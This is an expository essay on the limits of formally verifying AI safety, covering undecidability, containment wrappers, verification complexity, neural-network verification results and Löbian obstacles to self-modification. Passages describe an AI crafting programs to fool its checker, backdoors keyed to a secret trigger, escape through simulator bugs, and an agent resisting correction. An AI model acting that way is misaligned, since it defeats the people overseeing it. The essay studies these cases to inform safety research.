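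*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds on the same construction and measures how often checkers run into difficulty on small programs with one forbidden operation. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, every one that performed the operation did so by its sixth step. Checkers that gave a verdict only on conclusive evidence classified 98.2% of these programs and made no mistakes. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for only eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length. A 128-step test missed none of the programs known to be unsafe.

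Unlike a random program, an AI might try to fool its checker. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a program that searches for the checker's certificate that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The checker can never certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe because it never performs the operation. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. An AI that knew how its checker worked could produce many such programs, but a sound checker would refuse them all.

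Alfonseca and colleagues end with a similar practical point. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people open apps every day, confident that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. They doubt that people should be as confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how adaptable such a machine would be, and the halting problem adds little support for it.

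### The reply from Cambridge

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Their main point is that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for any program, whereas engineers study particular programs.

This reply is inadequate as it stands, because fixing the program leaves the same difficulty with its inputs. HaltHarm is a particular program, only two lines long, yet no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. The same is true of any fixed program that runs whatever its input specifies and passes the results to the world. An AI that deals with the public will receive inputs nobody has listed.

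The reply still holds because a safety guarantee doesn't require a verdict on each input. An engineer wants to know whether *any* input makes the program do harm. HaltHarm does harm when given a machine that stops at once, so it is unsafe and nobody should connect it to anything. It is undecidable which of its other runs would do harm, but an engineer who has already rejected the program doesn't need to know.

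Second, CSER argues that Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the AI executing arbitrary programs as subroutines, and that designers could build an AI that doesn't. It says the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible machine would run routines likely to finish and to help. CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort".

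More recent work makes that last claim hard to accept. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that one fixed language model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, can simulate any algorithm on any input. A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, feeding each piece back in. The proof uses a very simple kind of computer that reads two symbols from the front of a string, adds one or two to the end, and moves along. With a certain set of 1,857 rules, this computer can run any algorithm. An automated search found a prompt with which Llama 4 followed every rule correctly, and checking all 1,857 completes the proof.

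Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks. They left the random networks unchanged and trained only a translation scheme for the symbols going in and out. Networks above a certain size could also follow all the rules.

Universality can therefore arise in a system whose makers didn't intend it. But the result weakens the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues at least as much as CSER's. If a network full of random numbers can simulate any Turing machine, that requirement is very easy to meet and can't be what makes a superintelligence hard to contain. The result also requires an outer loop that lets the string grow without limit. Engineers write that loop, and ordinary language models stop at a maximum length.

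Developers often want their systems to run programs that nobody has seen before, and AI agents now routinely write code and submit it for execution. So an AI that never executes arbitrary subroutines is possible, but few people might buy it. CSER's reply doesn't depend on such an AI, though. Its examples of successful formal verification include a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented, and the purpose of an operating system is to run other people's programs. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss verification because it covers only restricted classes of programs, while superintelligent machines will use languages in which one can write any program. But a language that can express undecidable programs can also express programs that are easy to verify.

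### An unrestricted simulator in a wrapper

Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse. The AI contains a simulator that will run any program p on any input x. The designer puts a wrapper around the simulator.

```
ALLOWED = open vent, close vent, water for one minute, do nothing

wrapper(p, x):
    action = do nothing
    repeat at most 1,000,000 times:
        advance a sealed simulation of p on x by one step
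        if the simulation has stopped:
            if its output is in ALLOWED: action = its output
            leave the loop
    emit action
```

Only the last line sends anything to the greenhouse, and it sends the value of "action". That value starts out on the list. The one line that can change it runs only after a check that the new value is also on the list. So whatever p and x are, the wrapper sends one of the four listed actions. It also always finishes, because the loop has a limit.

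This guarantee covers every input, and the argument for it doesn't depend on what p does. The program p could be a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, or something written by a superintelligence. If p is HaltHarm and the machine inside it stops in time, the simulation will try to output HarmHumans(), which is not on the list, so the wrapper will emit "do nothing". The wrapper will also emit "do nothing" if the machine doesn't stop in time, so nobody has to find out whether the machine would ever stop.

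Without the step limit, the list would still keep the wrapper from emitting anything forbidden, but the wrapper might run forever without emitting anything, and the tomatoes would die.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Control has to either allow or block R as it is, whereas the wrapper replaces R with a different program. Pérez-Acle makes the same distinction about monitors that intercept a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. Computer scientists have long studied the general method, which they call program rewriting. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, characterises exactly which security policies it can enforce. Hamlen's dissertation shows that rewriting can enforce more policies than all the other approaches known at the time combined.

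The wrapper makes p less useful. If p needs 1,000,001 steps to work out that the vent should close, the answer is lost. If p discovers that the boiler is leaking, it can't tell anyone. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such containment strategy gives up the system's generality, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. This wrapper mainly gives up generality. The proof also assumes that the simulator is sealed. If a bug in the simulator let p write to the memory holding "action", the proof would no longer apply, and a very capable p might be good at finding such bugs.

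### What the wrapper leaves open

Even a wrapper that works perfectly could flood the greenhouse by emitting "water for one minute" six hundred times in a row, since each output is on the list.

The designer can add a counter that limits watering to twenty minutes a day, and the same kind of proof will cover it. But some harms depend on conditions outside the program. Opening the vent helps the plants on a hot afternoon but can kill them on a frosty night. Even the default action, "do nothing", can kill them if the vent is already open when the frost arrives. To rule out dead plants, the designer needs a description of how temperature, water and plants affect one another (a world model), and a proof about the greenhouse will be only as good as that description.

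Shortening the list of answers an AI may give helps less than one might hope. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. But twenty such answers can pick out any one of 1,048,576 messages, and a single wrong "yes" can do plenty of harm if the question was whether a bridge is safe to cross.

The original proof has the same weakness. It treats harm as an instruction, HarmHumans(), in the programming language. If harm were an instruction, designers could delete it from the language and the containment problem would be solved. Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that HarmHumans() stands for any sequence of ordinary actions that ends in somebody getting hurt. The proof works just as well on that reading, and designers couldn't simply delete ordinary actions, such as watering in a greenhouse. But then someone has to specify which sequences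 cause harm, and in which circumstances. Pérez-Acle calls the forbidden operation "a specified event, not a model of harm". The proof assumes we know what counts as harm, which is a large part of what we would like to find out for a real AI.

### Designed, or arrived from outer space?

Wrappers and proofs are much easier to produce for a system designed with them in mind, and Russell builds his position on this. He says the task is to design machines so that we don't have to work out how to control them once they are finished and highly intelligent. A machine we first meet in that state "might as well have arrived from outer space", and he puts our chances of controlling a superintelligent entity from there at roughly zero. He therefore rejects methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, such as copying a human brain into software or breeding programs by simulated evolution.

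The economist Robin Hanson objects to the first of these exclusions. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that emulated brains would be basically human minds, so an argument against creating them would also apply to creating people, whose aims are just as opaque. He has a point about opacity, but people can't copy themselves or run at a thousand times normal speed.

Yampolskiy concedes that Russell is right in theory, but replies that in practice most developers aren't trying to build safe systems, so we will probably have to deal with whatever general AI is easiest to make. He estimates the odds from attendance at a leading machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, which attracts over 10,000 people, perhaps 100 of whom go to a safety workshop. On that basis, about 1% of researchers are safety-minded. If each of them is ten times as productive as the others, which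 is a generous assumption, the 100 count as 1,000 against 9,900 others, or about 9% of the resulting 10,900. That is his upper estimate of the chance that the first general AI will be developed with safety in mind from the start, which leaves about 91% for an arbitrary one.

The number is unreliable because it depends mostly on the factor of ten, which Yampolskiy chose arbitrarily. A factor of one gives 1%, and a factor of a hundred gives 50%. Workshop attendance is also a poor measure of who cares about safety, since people who care about it may not attend.

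The calculation also assumes that each researcher has an equal chance of building the first general AI, but large organisations build these systems. If 1% of researchers are safety-minded and a company hires 500 at random, the chance that it hires at least one of them is over 99%. One safety-minded researcher among 500 may not have much influence, so 99% is no better an estimate than 9%. Both figures start from the same 1%, and they differ because of their assumptions about how companies make decisions, which a head count at a conference doesn't measure.

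Even if the 9% were right, Yampolskiy's conclusion that Rice's limits will apply in practice would not follow. A program written without any thought for safety is still one particular program, which may be easy or hard to check. Good intentions don't make a program easy to analyse either, and CSER grants that complex software can have unintended consequences whoever writes it.

How developers build an AI matters more. Yampolskiy expected brain emulation and simulated evolution to account for much of the effort, but the strongest systems today are neural networks, which fit neither side of Russell's contrast very well. Engineers choose the network's structure, the training data and the score that training is meant to improve. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the score is good. Nobody chooses those numbers or can tell from them what the network will do. Yampolskiy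 quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who calls machine-learning systems "notoriously opaque".

So a trained network is partly designed and partly found. We can often prove things about the designed part, as we did for the greenhouse. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, and the loop around it stops at a maximum length. Engineers know both facts before training begins, because they hold whatever the model's billions of numbers turn out to be. But the list contains the pieces of every sentence anyone might write, so these facts don't rule out harmful advice. Whether the model will give a stranger good or dangerous advice depends on the numbers, and at present developers learn about that mostly by trying the model out. In that respect it is like a program from outer space, except that its makers can keep the training records, look inside it, and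 retrain it if they don't like what they find.

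## Does limiting the machine's size or running time remove the obstacle?

The halting theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, since each bit is 0 or 1. If it runs without input, each state determines the next, so if it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. Within 2^M steps, it must either stop or repeat a state. Running it for 2^M steps therefore shows whether it ever stops.

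Inputs don't change this. Each combination of state and input signal leads to one next state, so a checker can trace every state that any sequence of inputs, however long, could lead to. If none of those states issues the forbidden command, the program is safe. Strictly speaking, then, undecidability does not apply to any computer ever built.

Even a machine with limited memory can have too many states to check. Ten bytes, enough to store ten characters of plain text, have 2^80 states, or about 1.2 × 10^24. A checker that examined 10^18 states a second would need two weeks to get through them. With 20 more bits of memory, it would need 40,000 years. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. Memory of just 34 bytes has more states than that, and a kilobyte has about 10^2466.

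But some properties can be proved without checking every case. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. In principle, one could solve the game by working backwards from the final positions, but no computer could visit them all. Yet anyone can prove that a bishop never leaves the colour of square it starts on. The proof needs only the rule for how a bishop moves, and it covers every position.

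### Building from parts that stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can test arbitrary AI systems for alignment. They conclude that engineers should stop trying to do so and instead build systems whose design guarantees alignment. The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

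This approach assumes that someone has already written a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. Engineers would start from a finite set of components that provably satisfy the judge, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve this property. Anything they build in finitely many steps would then also satisfy the judge.

The main example is an ordinary feed-forward neural network. It performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes, as does any finite stack of such networks. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L inputs and have the judge assess each output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is impractical because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits and would require 2^24,576 runs. Melo and colleagues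 therefore prefer a filter, which works like the greenhouse wrapper but uses a judge instead of a list. The judge checks each output as it appears, and the system replaces any rejected output with a dummy one that the judge accepts.

The filter works if the judge always finishes and accepts at least one output for every input. How much it guarantees depends on the judge. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. This step guarantees that the number is in that range, but it doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

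Combining approved components also works better for halting than for harmlessness. If programs A and B both stop, then A followed by B stops. But two programs that are harmless separately may cause harm when connected, for example if one writes commands as text and the other executes whatever text it receives. Melo and colleagues leave it to future work to identify operations that would preserve the judge's approval in a language model.

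Loops can also keep a system from stopping. A language model might never produce the token that marks the end of its text, so only a maximum length guarantees that it stops. An AI agent adds an outer loop that calls the model repeatedly, so a judge that waits for the agent's final output might wait forever. The proposed remedy is a counter for the whole system, or a parameter inside the model that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps.

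Melo and colleagues say that once halting is decidable, other properties, including alignment, become decidable too. This claim is too strong, because Rice's result holds even for programs that always finish. Adding a counter that stops the program within N steps repairs the argument, because the program can then read at most N symbols of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. The argument therefore needs a known limit on running time, rather than only a guarantee that the program will eventually stop.

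Another way to make a system stop, which both versions of the paper suggest, is to penalise it for running too long. The journal version expresses this as the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper says that this guarantees halting mathematically. But a counter stops the machine whatever its aims are, whereas a penalty works only if the machine really maximises U. The paper's own starting point is the worry that a trained model may pursue something other than the function its designers specified.

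Melo and colleagues are clear that guaranteeing a machine will halt makes it decidable whether the machine is aligned, but does not make it aligned. For example, a machine that must stop within an hour can still do a lot of damage before then.

### One machine or every finite machine?

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as six people and who knows whom. Some first-order sentences are true in every finite structure. For example, "if the objects stand in a line, one of them comes last" is true in all of them, but false for the infinite line of whole numbers. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure and no others.

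The proof uses the fact that the halting problem is unsolvable. For any program, we can write a sentence that describes a run from start to stop, with the time steps and memory cells as the objects. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops. If the program never stops, the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that runs forever. Since we can identify the programs that stop by running them, the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

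Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether any one finite system is safe. But he argues that a safety certificate for an artificial general intelligence must hold across all possible finite hardware configurations, because the system may modify itself into any of them. On this view, limiting machines to finite, halting ones makes safety decidable for each machine but leaves it undecidable for the class of all finite machines.

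Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but few people need a certificate that covers all finite structures. The operator of a deployed system has to check only one. A manufacturer who sells a controller with anything from a kilobyte to a gigabyte of memory has more to check, but only finitely many different machines fit into a gigabyte. Gumbau Mezquita states this middle case as "all configurations up to size n, for all n", and rightly says that it amounts to all finite structures, but the manufacturer knows n. An AI that rebuilds itself could outgrow any particular n, unless the specification limits the hardware it may use. People might fail to enforce that limit, but the theorem doesn't bear on whether they would.

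Some engineers want a result for every size, for example when they design a protocol that any number of computers may join. They need a proof only for their own protocol, not a method that certifies every correct one. They can often get that proof by showing that if the protocol works for k computers, it works for k + 1. The proof about the greenhouse wrapper doesn't depend on the size of the memory, so it covers every size.

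### What checking costs in the worst case

The limits that apply to finite systems are on time and memory. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed grows with the problem's size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In EXPSPACE the memory may grow exponentially. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. For complete problems in the first three classes, every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, there is a proof that no fast method exists.

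*AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results of this type, including one by Guy Katz and colleagues on neural networks, one by Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke on model checking, and one from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025).

| Result | What the checker must decide | For which systems | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
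| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | Whether a simple condition on inputs and outputs holds | ReLU networks | NP-complete |
| Sistla and Clarke, 1985 | Whether every run satisfies a formula about the order of events | Finite-state systems | PSPACE-complete |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | Whether the system accepts any text at all, or whether two systems accept the same texts | Transformers with "unique hard attention" and no limit on text length | EXPSPACE-complete |
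| Yao | Whether the system is safe on every input | Systems flexible enough to represent any logical formula | coNP-complete |

Großmann points out that these results describe the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. They also describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, so they apply to families of problems. Whether one particular network is safe is a single question with no complexity class, though answering it may still take impractically long.

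In a ReLU network, each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear function and is easy to check. Verification is hard because there can be so many on-off patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 units each, which allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Some early attempts to verify them took days or never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 properties tested on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

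The tools manage this by ruling out most of the patterns at once. Suppose a unit computes 2x + 3 and the question concerns only inputs x between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between 1 and 5, so the unit is always on and the tool can skip every pattern in which it is off. The tool passes such bounds from layer to layer, and splits the problem in two only where a unit could be on or off and the bounds are too loose to settle the question. In the worst case, these bounds hardly ever help.

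Sistla and Clarke's result concerns model checking, a standard way to verify hardware and control software. An engineer writes a formula such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and a tool checks it against every possible run of the system. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually short. For a given formula, the time grows only in proportion to the number of states the system can be in. But that number can double with every extra bit of memory, which is the problem we started with.

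Transformers are the networks behind modern language models. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified version in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other position rather than to a weighted mixture of many. They show that a small transformer of this kind can check whether a text is a correct record of an enormous count. For a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n, the shortest text it accepts can have at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, this number has 309 digits.

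No deployed model could receive such a text, because every deployed model has a maximum input length. If we consider only texts up to that length, anyone who finds an accepted text can confirm it by running the model once. This puts the problem in NP, provided we count the length limit as part of the problem's size. It is still hard, but much easier than EXPSPACE. Limits on numerical precision also matter. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a proof by Marco Sälzer and co-authors that verification is undecidable for some transformers whose numbers have unlimited precision.

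Yao starts from a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding whether it is is coNP-complete. Yao adds that the result still holds when some error is tolerated, as long as the tolerance is below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. A tolerance that low doesn't allow even one unsafe combination of inputs. If a system has 100 yes-or-no inputs and every combination is equally likely, the smallest non-zero error rate is about 1 in 10^30.

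Yao then claims that a requirement of one error in a billion is in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because by Yao's own formula the threshold falls as the system becomes more expressive. For a complex system, one in a billion is far above the threshold, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Yao also defends the focus on worst cases, arguing that a capable AI will look for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case. The argument has some merit, but it concerns the worst input to a given system, while the complexity results concern the worst system a verifier could be given. A proof of safety already covers every input, including those an adversary would look for. The complexity results become a problem when the adversary can choose the system under inspection, which is sometimes possible. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger protected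 by a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the trigger would require breaking the cryptography. A dishonest supplier could build such a system. A sound verifier would never certify it, and a cautious buyer would refuse it, along with any honest system the verifier couldn't certify.

### How large a network can the tools verify?

The 2026 competition gives a good picture of what the tools can do. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

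The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The task was to determine whether small changes to a picture, affecting anything from a single pixel to the whole image, could change the label. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark were far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them had cut them down to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

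Leading AI companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is nearly 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16 and over two million times as many as the largest of those vision transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as still "largely out of reach" of practical verification.

Size is only one obstacle to verification. One benchmark uses six image classifiers that their developers trained to be easy to verify. Given 1,000 seconds per question, the verification tool α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. For one pair of networks trained on the same task, the wider one caused 1,433 timeouts and the narrower one 658. The special training also has a drawback. The most accurate of the six classifies 85% of test pictures correctly, but the tool could certify that its answers would withstand tiny changes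 to the picture for only 60%.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. They also note that many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round numbers, so the running network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

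In one of the competition's language benchmarks, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses 30 numbers per sentence to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools have to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout a region that contains several rewordings of the same question. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662. Each proof they found covers only the small classifier, and doesn't apply to a new rewording if the language model places it outside the region.

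## Can a system prove that its successor or its supervisor is safe?

A proof about a network no longer applies once the network changes, and an AI system might rewrite its own program or build a successor. People could try to verify each new version, but they may be too slow, or the new version too complicated. Alternatively, the system could check its own changes and make only those it can prove safe. Gödel's second theorem poses a problem for this approach, because it shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The exact difficulty comes from a closely related theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

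### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system of the kind that Gödel's theorems cover, and let φ be any statement in its language. One might expect F to prove "if F proves φ, then φ" for every φ, since this merely expresses confidence in F's proofs. Löb showed that F proves it only when F already proves φ itself. With ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

if F ⊢ Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then F ⊢ φ.

It follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F proves the conditional but not φ. Let F* be F with ¬φ added as an axiom. F* is consistent, because otherwise F could prove φ by contradiction. F* proves ¬φ, so by the conditional it also proves that F does not prove φ, which is equivalent to saying that F* is consistent. F* therefore proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do. So F must prove φ.

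Suppose φ is Goldbach's conjecture. Unless F proves the conjecture, F cannot prove that any proof of it in F would be correct. This is not a problem for someone who already has such a proof, because its steps establish the conjecture in F directly. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to trusting proofs in general before anyone has produced them.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to AI systems that build similar systems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version, in which an agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which may be very clever but which nobody has to trust, proposes an action together with a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is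 at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than its default.

Suppose an agent like this runs the greenhouse, and the proofs have to show that an action won't kill the tomatoes. The suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has a better suggester and the same verifier. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since a successor whose every action it could work out in advance would be no smarter than itself. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, which MIRI's *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls "Vingean reflection". The argument would go like this:

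1. The successor takes an action other than the default only if T proves that the action is harmless.
2. If T proves that an action is harmless, it is harmless.
3. So, provided the default is harmless, everything the successor does is harmless.

T can prove step 1 from the text of the successor's program. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for all actions only if it already proves that every action is harmless, including opening the vent on a frosty night. A system that proves this can't be used to protect the tomatoes. So if T is useful, it does not prove step 2, and the agent has to reject the successor. The designers relied on the same three steps when they built the agent, but they could take step 2 from their own belief in T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the agent's problem the Löbian obstacle. It also arises for reasoners with limited time and memory, because a version of Löb's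 theorem applies to them.

One way around this problem is to let the successor use a weaker system. Let T₀ be the usual axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows 1,000 rewrites, but the agent still runs out eventually, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor.

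Designers might instead give T an axiom that its own proofs are reliable, but this makes T inconsistent. To show how such confidence goes wrong, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a certain button. The agent can press it now or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle therefore prevents this failure, and a solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

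### Partial solutions and what they cost

A more promising result, due to Fallenstein, is an infinite sequence of formal systems that prove only truths. Each system proves that the next is reliable about claims that a checkable condition, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t", holds at every time t. An agent can move to the next system each time it rewrites itself, with no limit on the number of rewrites. The restriction to such claims still allows safety properties like "the AI never issues the forbidden command". It excludes "someone will eventually press the button", so an agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify putting off the button indefinitely.

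*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes a remaining problem with such constructions. An agent that can trust only the next system in a sequence can't trust an exact copy of itself, so it has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. Without some construction of this kind, an agent with a strict safety requirement would prefer to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will be safe tomorrow. Another construction in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lets an agent trust copies of itself, but only about future decisions and only for some of its goals.

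The same summary describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes the theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. An easy remedy is to write down the whole proof and check it again. In a related puzzle, an agent sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action after long calculation. Taking the same action would save time, but the agent can't conclude that the action is safe. A commenter objects that the agent shouldn't be able to conclude this, because some version of the agent has to do the checking. Otherwise, a perfect predictor could tell the agent that it was about to take some action, and the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was.

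Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically help, though it is a natural thing to try because real systems rarely need certainty. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* warns that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, and almost the same procrastination paradox arises in one of them.

*Logical Induction* (2016) did better, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily while a theorem prover runs in the background. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the algorithm as a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, and its price on day n is the probability of φ on that day. The only requirement is that no trader with a fast strategy and limited losses can make unlimited profits. If a share's price swung between 40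 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle.

This market handles self-reference well. Consider, for each day n, the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents as n grows. For any computable limit that grows with n, the price of the sentence "T has no contradiction with a proof shorter than this limit" approaches $1. The price of "T has no contradiction" does not, as it should be given Gödel's second theorem.

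The market can also trust its later self. If it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it now gives φ a probability of roughly 95% or more. The agent in the greenhouse had no equivalent. But the theorem concerns the limit as n grows, so it doesn't show whether a particular agent has been running long enough to deserve that trust. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the result is about the beliefs of one reasoner that thinks for longer, whereas a successor may be a different program with different aims.

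More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust through preferences instead of proofs. An agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self. The paper shows that an agent which chooses its whole plan at the outset, with a response to every possible observation, never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. The result assumes that how well the agent does depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For any plan with self-modification, there is then another plan without it that produces the same behaviour and does just as well. But this agent settles everything in one decision at the start, so its later selves have nothing left to decide.

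Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that decides one step at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions never work against each other. That assumption can fail. For example, an agent might be offered $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, with no memory of its first press. If it believes it pressed red the first time, it will press red again. They admit that their result depends too heavily on this assumption, and offer further results with weaker assumptions, all as mathematical sketches.

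Trust in this sense also doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with terrible goals may be content with its future self, which would be a disadvantage for people who want to correct it. Demski and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to the relation between an AI and people, so that the AI doesn't want to interfere when someone tries to modify it.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita makes a much broader claim, that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next self-modification. The argument represents self-modification as an update rule that turns any program into its next version. It assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what the program computes, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the update. A program is defined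 as stable if it is safe and stays safe, or is unsafe and stays unsafe. Under these assumptions, some programs are stable and others are not, and stability depends only on what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether it is stable.

This proof is correct, but the claim about systems known to be safe does not follow from it, because the stable programs include unsafe ones that stay unsafe. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is "safe" if it finishes on every input, and the update makes it run for ever on every input except 0. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now therefore also knows that it won't be safe after the update, but no algorithm can decide whether the program was safe to begin with.

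The claim is true for some other update rules. Suppose a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on input 0, and the update makes it finish running on input 1 before it answers on input 0. A safe program then stays safe exactly when it stops on input 1, and no algorithm can decide this for every safe program.

Whether anyone can predict whether a system will stay safe depends on its update rule, which designers can choose. Suppose the system keeps its old version unless a proposed new one comes with a proof in T that it is safe. Checking a finite proof always finishes, and if T's theorems are true and the first version is safe, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita grants that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though it rules out some self-improvement, and that a system which must supply proofs will have to forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long. These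 are real limits on self-improvement, but they don't make it impossible to predict that the system will stay safe.

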